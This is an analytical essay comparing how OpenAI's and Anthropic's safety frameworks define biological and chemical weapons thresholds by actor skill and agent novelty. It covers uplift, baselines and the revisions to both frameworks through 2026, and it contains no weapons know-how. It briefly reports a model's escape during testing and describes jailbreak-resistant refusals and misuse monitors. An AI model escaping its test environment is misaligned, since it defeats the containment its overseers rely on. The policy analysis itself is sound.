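# Actor skill and agent novelty in the biological and chemical thresholds of AI safety frameworks

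## Two questions behind a threshold: who is helped, and to make what

A frontier safety framework sets out which catastrophic risks an AI developer watches for in its most capable models, how it tests for them, and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The first ones appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI the first version of its Preparedness Framework. By June 2025 more than a dozen companies had one, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, but Anterola, Ball and colleagues note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that laws increasingly require them, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53.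 They also complain that companies set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification.

Frameworks use if-then rules, and the "if" is usually a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. A developer could instead set a threshold for the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or for the probability and size of the harm itself, which matter most but are very hard to estimate. Capability is a better guide to danger than computing power and easier to estimate than harm, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes it as the most common choice for biology.

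OpenAI has two such levels, High and Critical. High requires safeguards before a model's release, and Critical requires them during its development. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High for biological and chemical risk. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). These rules may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

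Many thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are unusual in that they specify whom a model helps as well as what it helps them make. OpenAI's High level concerns a novice who makes a known agent, and its Critical level concerns an expert who makes something novel. The person matters because governments built biological weapons decades before anyone trained a language model, so a finding that a model can help somebody build one is informative only if we know whom it helps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it is "net new", meaning that without frontier AI nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator.

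A threshold also needs to name the product, because helping trained scientists can be legitimate. Amgen and Moderna, for example, are customers for OpenAI's biology models because they want that help. It becomes alarming when it lets a scientist make something terrible that she could not have made before, or that nobody could.

### Access and novelty

The pairing goes back at least to the summer of 2023, when *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) sorted AI tools into two classes by the harm each might do. Large language models, which learn from text, spread existing knowledge. They can explain, plan and troubleshoot, so they may lower the barriers to weapons that specialists already know how to make. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein sequences, and help design new proteins or other agents. They may raise the ceiling of harm by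 enabling pathogens substantially worse than any found in nature. Sandbrink called most of this speculative and asked for evidence.

Sandbrink's argument about barriers rests on history, especially the case of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995 and killed 13 people. Biosecurity specialists still cite the case, as The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows. Aum also tried and failed to make biological weapons. One hypothesis Sandbrink reports is that the cult's lead scientist did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. A knowledgeable assistant could have quickly explained the difference to him.

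Sandbrink drew a two-by-two diagram whose axes are the presence or absence of language models and of design tools. With neither, few people can do large-scale harm. Language models alone bring existing capabilities to more people, while design tools alone raise the limit on what already capable people can do. With both, more people can reach that higher limit.

OpenAI adopted the distinction in a January 2024 study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan biological threats. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* cites Sandbrink and names the two routes "increased access" and "increased novelty". The researchers tested only access, which they considered the more immediate danger because language models were strongest at pulling together existing information. They recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, gave half of each group the internet alone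 and the other half GPT-4 as well, and set them tasks on existing threats. The gains were small and statistically inconclusive. The researchers listed help with novel threats among the study's limitations and said, without giving evidence, that it was unlikely to arrive before help with existing ones.

Between these papers and the thresholds now in force, access came to be associated with novices and novelty with experts. When the Frontier Model Forum explained in 2025 how developers model threats, its examples were low- and moderate-skilled people with known chemical weapons and high-skilled people with novel biological weapons. The two distinctions are separate, though it is natural to pair them, since existing knowledge would help novices most and experts are the most likely to do something new with a design tool. Sandbrink's historical cases include a microbiologist working for al-Qaeda,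 the researchers of Iraq's state programme, and Aum's lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology. All of them were trained, and he thinks that a language model might have helped them with agents that others had already mastered.

The distinction between specialised biological tools and general models has also become less clear. Specialised tools have multiplied. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a count of 1,107 across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. General models have also moved into biology. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as OpenAI's general flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and Infobae lists only two differences, in what the model will answer and who may use it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that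 general AI agents which operate specialised tools may make misuse both more accessible and more sophisticated, which would place them in Sandbrink's box for both effects.

### The grid

If one replaces Sandbrink's tools with people and products, the result is a grid with a skill axis and an agent axis.

| | Known agent | Novel agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | Someone with basic technical training makes an agent that specialists can already make. *OpenAI's High level.* | Someone with basic technical training makes an agent that has no precedent. *No OpenAI level.* |
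| **Expert** | A trained specialist makes an existing agent faster, more cheaply or more reliably. *No OpenAI level.* | A trained specialist makes a highly dangerous agent that has no precedent. *OpenAI's Critical level.* |

OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so a person with some laboratory coursework would count and a person with none might not. The usual criterion for an expert is a doctorate in a relevant field. A known agent is one that already exists and whose dangers scientists have described, while a novel agent is one that nobody has made or encountered before. A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical level if it is connected to laboratory equipment and completes the whole production of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. The grid cannot show this second route because it involves no person being helped.

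Both axes are scales, though the thresholds divide each into two categories. Anterola and colleagues use four tiers of people: a novice with basic science training, a semi-skilled person at master's level, an expert team with laboratory access, and a state programme. They also place "enhanced" agents between known and novel ones. In their table of scenarios, skill and novelty still rise together. The novice appears only with a known agent, the expert team appears only with an enhanced or novel one, and nobody without a doctorate makes a new agent.

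In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found full consensus among the companies on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled people. Several companies also had thresholds for experts, but the Forum did not claim the same agreement on those.

### What uplift measures

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success with a model, compared with a stated baseline without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 in 100 novices trying to make a known agent would succeed with the internet alone, and 6 in 100 would succeed with a model as well. Their uplift is 4 percentage points, and their chance of success triples. If the model raises experts' success rate with the same agent from 40 in 100 to 50 in 100, their uplift is larger in percentage points, at 10, but smaller in relative terms, at 25%.

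The frameworks give no unit for comparing how much the model helped each group. The Frontier Model Forum observes that companies describe uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" and then have to judge case by case what the word covers.

Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. If the comparison is with everything now available, including other companies' models, and those already bring the novices to 5 in 100, the uplift for the same model shrinks from 4 points to 1. If this happens with every release, no single model looks dangerous even though the novices' chances keep rising. OpenAI guards against this by comparing with the tools available in 2021, but that comparison becomes more artificial each year. The Forum regards the right baseline as an open question.

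Uplift is also only one part of the danger. Anterola and colleagues write the expected harm from one kind of attack as a product:

expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm each success does. Uplift, as defined above, is a change in P. In our invented example, if 50 novices a year attempt the known agent, their expected successes rise from 1 to 3. If 2 experts a year attempt a novel agent and the model raises their chance of success from 10 to 15 per cent, their expected successes rise from 0.2 to 0.3. The novices therefore account for twenty times as many extra successes, and the experts' cell is worse only if one success with the novel agent does more than twenty times the harm of one with the known agent.

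OpenAI's reasons for its levels fit this formula fairly well. It justifies High by the likelihood and frequency of attacks, which correspond to N and P, and Critical by a death toll that could reach millions, which corresponds to h. But when Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the method to biology, they judged the evidence too thin to support a quantitative threshold. N may also change. Sandbrink points out that if AI makes laboratory work merely look easier, more people will try it, which raises the chance that one of them succeeds.

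### Agent, weapon, threat vector

People use these three terms loosely, and the thresholds depend on the differences between them.

An agent is the harmful thing itself: a virus, a bacterium, a toxin or a poisonous chemical. A weapon is an agent together with the means to use it against people. OpenAI's 2024 study divides the path to a biological threat into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, and someone who has acquired an agent may still be unable to complete the last three stages. States have found even finished weapons hard to use. Sandbrink recounts that the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might harm friendly troops. Iraq never deployed its own, probably because it doubted that they would work and feared retaliation. A model could therefore design a new agent without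 producing a new weapon, or produce a much worse weapon from an old agent by solving the problems of delivery.

A threat vector is a broader category than either. OpenAI uses the term for a route to severe harm, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes the two levels by their effect on such pathways. High capability could amplify existing pathways, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. A pathway runs from the idea to the victims, and any part of it could be new. On a literal reading, an old agent spread in a way that nobody has managed before might therefore count as a novel threat vector, although it belongs in the left-hand column of the grid. OpenAI's only example suggests a narrower reading, because it is a new agent comparable to the Class A agents of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which OpenAI describes as having high mortality and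 ease of transmission. Whether Critical covers new uses of old agents depends on how much weight one gives to the example.

### What the grid leaves open

OpenAI has no threshold for two cells of the grid, experts with known threats and novices with novel agents, and it is not obvious that these should be empty. Microsoft's framework as of May 2025, as the Frontier Model Forum reproduces it, covers the first by rating a model as Medium if it gives an expert some assistance with a known threat. The second is harder to place because it is unclear whether a novice could turn a design into anything physical, though AI agents that run specialised tools make this more plausible than it was in 2023. For each framework, the questions are which combinations have no threshold and whether another threshold covers them anyway.

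OpenAI ranks the expert with a novel agent above the novice with a known one. Microsoft's highest level covered both an expert's highly dangerous novel threat and a significant lowering of the barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one. Either case can come out as more severe in the arithmetic above, so it is unclear whether severity rises from the High cell to the Critical cell.

It is also unclear whether anyone can tell that an agent is novel. An assessor can check for known agents on a list, such as the one that the Australia Group, an association of states, keeps for export controls. But no list can include agents that do not exist yet, and Sandbrink expected design tools to produce harmful agents that resemble no known toxin or pathogen. Developers have begun to measure novelty indirectly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's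 description of a test in which the model invents methods for prediction tasks in computational biology and is graded separately on each method's novelty. OpenAI calls this a useful proxy for the kind of open-ended creativity that could lead to dangerous research. However, the test grades the novelty of software, not the novelty of a pathogen that the Critical threshold is concerned with.

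## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2026

The four levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered every combination of a novice or expert with a known or novel agent. Version 2 replaced the beta in April 2025, kept only High and Critical, and left two of those combinations uncovered. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which repeats High and Critical as tiers and adds a tier below them.

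The table shows how each of the three documents treats each kind of help. The beta's levels applied to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats together.

| What the model does | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Governance tiers, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers little more than textbooks and search engines | Low | No level | Tier 1 |
| Helps an expert create a known threat | Medium | No level | Tier 1 |
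| Enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector that is not highly dangerous | High | No level | Tier 1, on a broad reading |
| Enables someone with basic training to create a threat | High, with no mention of known or novel | High, for known threats only | Tier 2, for known threats only |
| Enables anyone, even without training, to create a known threat | Critical | High, by implication | Tier 2, by implication |
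| Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector | Critical | Critical | Tier 3 |
| Completes the whole production cycle without human intervention | Critical, for any regulated or novel CBRN threat | Critical, for biological threats only | Tier 3, for biological threats only |

### The four levels of 2023

The beta rated a model Low if it was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine, and Medium if the model gave existing experts meaningfully better help with a known threat, for instance by supplying tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn in the lab. OpenAI thought the added risk was limited because experts already have the knowledge and a reputation.

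A model reached High if it could enable an expert to develop a novel threat vector, or enable anyone with basic training (for example, an introductory undergraduate biology course) to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI did not specify whether the novice's threat had to be a known one, so the wording also covered novices with novel agents.

A model reached Critical if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector, enabled "anyone" to create a known threat, or could complete the whole production cycle by itself. For known threats, High and Critical therefore differed in whether the person needed an introductory course.

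The beta also graded novel threats by how dangerous they were, rating a weak one High and a highly dangerous one Critical. OpenAI wanted to catch the weak ones because it saw them as a leading indicator of catastrophic new threats, against which vaccines and other defences would be much weaker or nonexistent. It called its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

At that stage, OpenAI also intended to measure how much a model helped each group. The beta includes a sample scorecard, with placeholders in place of results, for a test in which undergraduates and people with doctorates attempt the same written task on existing agents, with and without the model.

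### What version 2 removed

OpenAI dropped the Medium level, which covered experts with a known threat, along with the Low level. It explained that the two levels "were not operationally involved" in its work under the framework. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* grants that every decent model would be at least Medium by then and that everybody agreed such models could be released. It objects that the lower levels helped people think about what different models can do, by giving them a scale from no danger to critical.

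OpenAI's explanation is only partly right. A Medium rating required no action, but under the beta OpenAI scored each model before and after adding safeguards, and could deploy it only if the second score was Medium or lower. For biology, this defined a safe enough model as one that, with its safeguards on, could at most help an expert with a known agent. Version 2 instead requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and none of its levels describes what a model should be limited to once they are in place.

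The framework also now counts an expert's novel threat only if it is highly dangerous. In 2023, a model that helped an expert create a less dangerous novel threat scored High, which blocked its release until OpenAI had added safeguards. A general model that gives experts this help will often reach High anyway, because it also helps novices. But a specialised tool that only a trained biologist can operate might help her make something new and moderately harmful without reaching any level.

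A model that can help people without training create a known biological or chemical threat was Critical in the beta and would be High in Version 2. Version 2 does not mention people without training, but a model that can guide them can presumably also guide someone with a technical background, which is enough for High. The beta would have required OpenAI to reduce the risk before developing the model any further, while Version 2 requires it to do so before release.

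Other changes narrowed the scope. OpenAI added the word "known" to the High threshold, which therefore no longer covers a novice working with a novel agent. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of research topics, on the grounds that the necessary expertise is classified and the materials are hard to get. It also restricted the clause on production without human help to biological threats. A model that made a chemical weapon from start to finish on its own would have been Critical in 2023, but the clause no longer covers it.

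### How High is worded

To reach High, a model must provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means uplift over a baseline, which OpenAI sets at unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Unlimited access makes the threshold harder to reach, because real novices rarely have every textbook and database, but the 2021 date makes it easier, because the comparison group has no modern chatbot.

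The assistance must also "enable" the novice, which sounds like a higher bar than being useful. OpenAI does not specify what success rate would count as enabling. If a model raised a novice's chances of success from almost nothing to 1 in 50, the relative increase would be large, but two careful assessors could still disagree on whether the model had enabled the novice.

At its High threshold, OpenAI is concerned with attacks by non-state actors. This helps to explain why the threshold is limited to novices, since a small group of amateurs, unlike a state programme, usually cannot hire specialists.

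The High threshold covers both biological and chemical threats, but OpenAI says in a footnote that it will prioritise biological tests, because biological threats are potentially more severe, and will use the results as indicators for the whole category. This is reasonable if biological and chemical abilities rise together, but a model that is unusually good at chemistry for its level in biology could be rated too low.

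### How Critical is worded

A model reaches Critical if it "can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". This part of the definition has hardly changed since 2023. In it, OpenAI does not define "expert", require the help to be meaningful, or name a baseline for comparison.

Rating a model still requires some comparison, because a model has not enabled an expert to do something she would have done anyway. For a general model that works through specialised software, the rating could depend on which tools the expert is assumed to have without it. If she has only the tools of 2021, the model gets credit for everything that newer biological design tools can do when it operates them, whereas if she already has those newer tools, it gets credit only for what it adds. OpenAI's "net new" test does refer to 2021, but OpenAI uses that test to choose which risks to track,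 not to rate models.

The phrase "highly dangerous" is the main limit on the threshold. OpenAI uses it to mean as severe as the US government's Class A agents, and it expects society to have few safeguards against such a threat. The verbs also differ slightly, as novices "create" a threat under High and experts "develop" one under Critical. It is unclear whether a convincing design on a computer would count as development.

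The other route to Critical involves no expert, because the model completes the production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat unaided. It is enough that the model "can be connected" to the necessary equipment, even if OpenAI has not built the laboratory. Regulated agents are known agents, because authorities can only restrict agents they can name, so Critical applies to known agents only through this route.

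Read literally, "without human intervention" rules out a model that needs a person to move even one sample by hand. OpenAI's reason in the beta was looser. It wrote that "significantly automating" the cycle would allow attacks on an unprecedented scale, and a model could automate the cycle to that degree while still needing a technician now and then. Version 2 omits this reason and explains Critical only by the danger of novel threat vectors. A model that occasionally needs a technician would usually still be High, because it would leave a novice with very little to do.

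### The rule behind the two levels

As a general rule in version 2, High capabilities increase existing risks, while Critical capabilities open a threat vector "with no ready precedent". The rule also applies to cyberattacks and to AI that improves itself.

The rule explains most of the changes since the beta. Helping laypeople make a known agent increases an existing danger, so it belongs at High, however many people are helped. In 2023 OpenAI put this capability at Critical because it would "maximally extend accessibility". OpenAI no longer treats wider access as a reason for Critical, which it now reserves for new kinds of threat and for production without human involvement.

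However, the rule doesn't mention skill. OpenAI distinguished novices from experts only when it applied the rule to biology and chemistry. Its cyber thresholds depend on how much of an attack the model can automate and how well protected the targets are. One could apply the rule to biology without mentioning people, by putting help with known threats at High and help with unprecedented ones at Critical. Helping an expert with a known agent would then count as High, since a model that makes experts faster or more reliable also increases an existing risk.

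The unaided route fits the rule less easily. If a model makes a regulated agent by itself, the agent has a precedent, so the method of making it must be the unprecedented part. That supports a broad reading of "threat vector", under which a new method of producing or spreading a known agent could be Critical. The broad reading seems better because, although the example of a novel agent supports the narrow one, OpenAI would have had no reason to include regulated agents if it had meant only new ones.

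### What each level requires

When a model reaches the High threshold in biology, OpenAI must protect it against theft with security controls that meet the company's High standard, and must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company. OpenAI lists several possible safeguards: the model can refuse harmful requests even when users try to trick it, monitors can catch people who get past the refusals, or the company can restrict access to people it trusts. Restricted access matters particularly for experts because it lets vetted scientists use abilities that the general public cannot.

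OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. This exception partly offsets the effect of the fixed 2021 baseline, because a rival's release can lower the safeguards that a model's rating requires, even though it cannot lower the rating itself.

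The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that in April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need during development. OpenAI's policy was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

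This instruction has been tested only once so far, in cybersecurity, where OpenAI used the same words. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. The company paused only the internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls. By 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some training and evaluation of Astra met the new requirements, but much other work remained paused. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at Critical in any category.

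This is defensible under version 2, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and it specified some within days. But it set them out in blog posts and internal requirements, and had not released the updated framework that was supposed to come first. If OpenAI handled biology the same way, a Critical rating would stop particular pieces of work until each met new controls that the company had written for itself. That would still be a real constraint, since the pauses did delay OpenAI, but a weaker one than "halt further development" suggests.

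### The Frontier Governance Framework

By 2026 OpenAI also had legal duties to explain how it manages these risks. It wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB-53) and the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the new document applies the relevant parts of that framework to specific regulations.

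The new document has three tiers for CBRN risks. Tier 2 repeats the definition of High almost word for word, including the novice and the 2021 baseline, and Tier 3 repeats that of Critical, but the examples are new. For Tier 2, OpenAI describes information that is comparable to a conversation with a subject-matter expert, hard for a non-specialist to find online, and good enough for successful troubleshooting. For Tier 3, it mentions the "discovery of novel agents, pathways" and a model that carries out the whole sequence from design to deployment. "Discovery" suggests that finding a new agent could count before anyone has produced it, and "pathways" further supports the broad reading of a threat vector.

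Tier 1 covers models that offer minimal advantage over a search engine, and also any model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". This restores part of what version 2 removed, the case of an expert with a known agent, but puts it in the lowest tier. The beta ranked this case above a model no better than a textbook, and now the two share a tier.

That phrase is also grammatically ambiguous. If "minor" limits only the uplift, a model could lower barriers for experts by any amount and remain in Tier 1, unless it reached Tier 2 or 3 some other way. If OpenAI meant only minor help to experts, then giving experts major help with known agents falls in no tier. OpenAI's examples do not settle which reading is right, because they range from finding relevant papers, which is trivial, to step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, which may not be.

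No tier has a fixed set of safeguards. OpenAI decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, and if it is too high, the company does not deploy the model without adding further protections. OpenAI therefore uses Tier 1 to record help to experts, much as it used Medium, without being obliged to respond to it.

The two documents also define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework defines it as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The governance document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would count under the governance document, but under the Preparedness Framework it would count only if it also caused thousands of grave injuries or hundreds of billions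 of dollars in damage. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo trains killed 13 people, which is below both documents' figures for deaths.

OpenAI acknowledges that definitions may differ between the two documents, because the governance document follows the law and the Preparedness Framework reflects OpenAI's own view of the most serious risks. Yet both contain the same sentence about novices and known threats, and OpenAI does not say whether each document's definition of harm determines which known threats count. If it does, a model that helps novices with an agent that might kill a hundred people could reach Tier 2 in the governance document without reaching High in the Preparedness Framework. If it does not, the difference between 50 deaths and thousands has no effect on the thresholds.

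### The rewrite that has not appeared

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already under way of a document that mostly dates to 2023. For biology that date is about half right, because the wording of Critical comes from the 2023 beta, but OpenAI substantially changed High in 2025. In the *Pacing* post, OpenAI wrote more mildly that it "will evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment and to reflect what future models can do. It cited Astra's cyber capabilities and another model's escape during testing, and did not mention biological weapons.

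As of early December 2026, there is no sign that OpenAI has published a successor to the April 2025 framework, so its biological and chemical wording is still current. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* shows that OpenAI was still using the existing levels in November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers with a rating of Critical, up from High for the previous version.

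Since August, OpenAI has published mostly about controlling its own models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to proceed, and a safety review before each new stage of development and release. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they want the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A developer could apply such a limit without considering whom the model helps or what it helps them make.

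## Anthropic's thresholds for non-novel and novel weapons

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a lower threshold for people with basic technical training and a higher one for experts. Since February 2026 it has used the headings "non-novel" and "novel" weapons production for them. In March 2025 the higher threshold covered help to state weapons programmes, and in February 2026 it covered weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Both versions applied whether or not the weapons were new, and Anthropic added novelty to the definition only in May 2026.

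Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and kept the May definition. In reports on its models, Anthropic calls the lower threshold CB-1 and the upper one CB-2.

### Three wordings of the upper threshold

The upper threshold first appeared as CBRN-4 in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). A model reached this threshold if it could substantially uplift weapons development by "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams. Anthropic's examples were designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, and dramatically reducing technical barriers. Any one of these was enough, so a model could have qualified only by making a state's production of a known agent much faster.

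An appendix gave a more concrete version, in which the model raises a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the capabilities of "a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team". The state-backed team is only the standard of comparison, so helping a private group of junior biologists would apparently have counted.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its entire policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new version left out radiological and nuclear weapons and introduced the heading "Novel chemical/biological weapons production". A model met the threshold under that heading if it could significantly help threat actors create or obtain, and then deploy, weapons that could do damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Anthropic named "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" only as an example of a threat actor.

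That definition doesn't require a new agent. The word "obtain" suggests an existing one, since nobody can obtain an agent that nobody has made. Smallpox is a known virus, and because routine vaccination against it ended decades ago, a team that obtained and spread it might do damage on that scale. Arguably, so few known agents could cause more harm than COVID-19 that the harm requirement almost implies a new one. Anthropic probably chose the heading for this reason, but readers had to infer it.

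In May 2026, version 3.3 changed the CB-2 test from whether a model can help a team to whether it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to novel development of weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team could use such a model to go from designing an agent to deploying it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

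| | March 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 to now |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who receives help** | A moderately resourced state programme with expert teams | Any threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| **Agent** | Known or novel | Known or novel, under the heading "Novel" | Novel development, including agent design |
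| **Amount of help** | Substantial uplift | Significant help | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist |
| **Required harm** | None stated | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The 2025 threshold refers to entry-level PhD biologists and the 2026 threshold to recent PhDs, who are much the same people. The 2026 threshold no longer requires them to have state backing.

### What the current wording requires

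Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team, given in a footnote, is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading international programmes. Anthropic adds that it is interested in teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors. A few million dollars would be a large budget for a lone scientist but a very small one for a state.

OpenAI's Critical level, by contrast, refers to "an expert" and mentions no budget. A model might enable a funded team to make something that a lone scientist could not make even with its help. Such a model would meet Anthropic's condition about who uses the model more easily than OpenAI's. The reverse is unlikely, since a model good enough for the lone scientist would presumably be good enough for the team.

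Another footnote gives hundreds as an example of the "small number" of specialists, so a model that can only replace an ordinary scientist who has a doctorate would not meet the threshold. But the count depends on how narrowly a field is defined. There may be hundreds of people who know one family of viruses extremely well, and many thousands of virologists. Anthropic does not say how narrow the specialism should be, so two assessors could disagree on whether the person a model replaces is scarce.

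The 2025 threshold required a model to bring a junior team close to the level of a world-class one. The current threshold requires the model only to stand in for the member a team lacks, but the team must then be able to complete all the stages Anthropic lists: agent design, verification and validation, formulation and dissemination. A model that produced a brilliant design but left the team stuck on formulation would not meet the threshold. This is a demanding condition, given how much trouble states have had turning agents into usable weapons.

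The definition also assumes that expertise is the main barrier. If materials or hands-on laboratory skill are bigger obstacles, a model could supply all of the specialist's knowledge and the team would still fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists tacit laboratory knowledge and the difficulty of acquiring what a weapon requires among the factors that remain hard to quantify.

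Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This is two years later than OpenAI's baseline, so the comparison team may have a chatbot as good as GPT-4. Because the date is fixed, as OpenAI's is, a rival's new release cannot reduce the measured uplift. But Anthropic does not make clear whether "AI models" includes specialised biological design tools, so it is uncertain which of these tools the comparison team has, as it is at OpenAI's Critical level.

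The required harm is an event with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19", which killed millions of people. This standard is hard to apply to chemical weapons because they do not spread from person to person. CB-2 formally covers chemical weapons, but I expect very few, if any, could cause harm on that scale, and both tests Anthropic ran for CB-2 on Claude Opus 4.8 were biological.

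Finally, "novel" describes the development and not the agent, and Anthropic lists agent design among the stages to include "as relevant". A new way of formulating or spreading an old agent could therefore count, if that is the step for which the team would have needed the specialist. OpenAI's "threat vector" has the same ambiguity. For Anthropic, the narrower reading, which requires a new agent, seems better because the team must accomplish "end-to-end agent design and deployment". Even so, the agent need not be wholly new. Anthropic says that one of its CB-2 tests measures a skill used in enhancing pathogens as well as designing novel toxins, so an enhanced version of a known pathogen probably counts.

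### The lower threshold

The type of actor described in Anthropic's lower threshold has not changed. In 2025, the threshold was called CBRN-3 and covered significant help to "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" in creating or obtaining and deploying CBRN weapons. CB-1 uses the same phrase. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of such a background. OpenAI's definition of a novice specifies a *relevant* technical background, so a mathematics graduate who has never worked in a laboratory fits Anthropic's description better than OpenAI's.

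The assumptions about that person have become vaguer. In 2025, Anthropic compared what an attacker could do with full access to the model against a baseline of what they could do with the online resources of 2023. It assumed the attacker had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. It acknowledged that the comparison was hard to make in practice. The current lower threshold includes neither the time limit nor the baseline, although the upper one now has its own baseline.

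CB-1 mentions novelty only in its heading. It applies to any chemical or biological weapon "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", which would cover a chemistry graduate's new agent as well as an existing one. OpenAI's High level, by contrast, includes the word "known" in its definition. If Anthropic treated its heading as part of the definition, a model that enabled the graduate to make a new agent would fall outside CB-1. The model might still reach CB-2, since a better-funded team with recent PhDs could presumably use the same help.

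The phrase about catastrophic damages dates from February 2026, and Anthropic did not define it. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Hardly any known agent could cause that much harm, so CB-1 presumably requires less. In February, the upper threshold began well above the harm caused by COVID-19, so it clearly required much more harm than CB-1. Since May, it has begun at roughly the level of COVID-19, which makes it harder to tell how much less harm would count as catastrophic for CB-1.

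### Did the May revision only clarify the threshold?

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, two days after the new wording took effect. It printed the old and new definitions side by side and called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It added that its past arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

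Elsewhere, Anthropic describes the update in stronger terms. It wrote on its policy page that the update "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section headed "Updated threshold for development of novel biological and chemical weapons". These descriptions are compatible with a clarification of intent, because a company can revise its wording to fit an unchanged purpose.

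A better test is to find a model that the two definitions treat differently. Suppose a team already includes a world-leading specialist, and a model greatly speeds up the team's work on a known virus that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The model crosses the threshold under the February wording, because it gives significant help with a sufficiently destructive weapon, but not under the May wording, because it has not replaced anyone and the team has designed nothing new.

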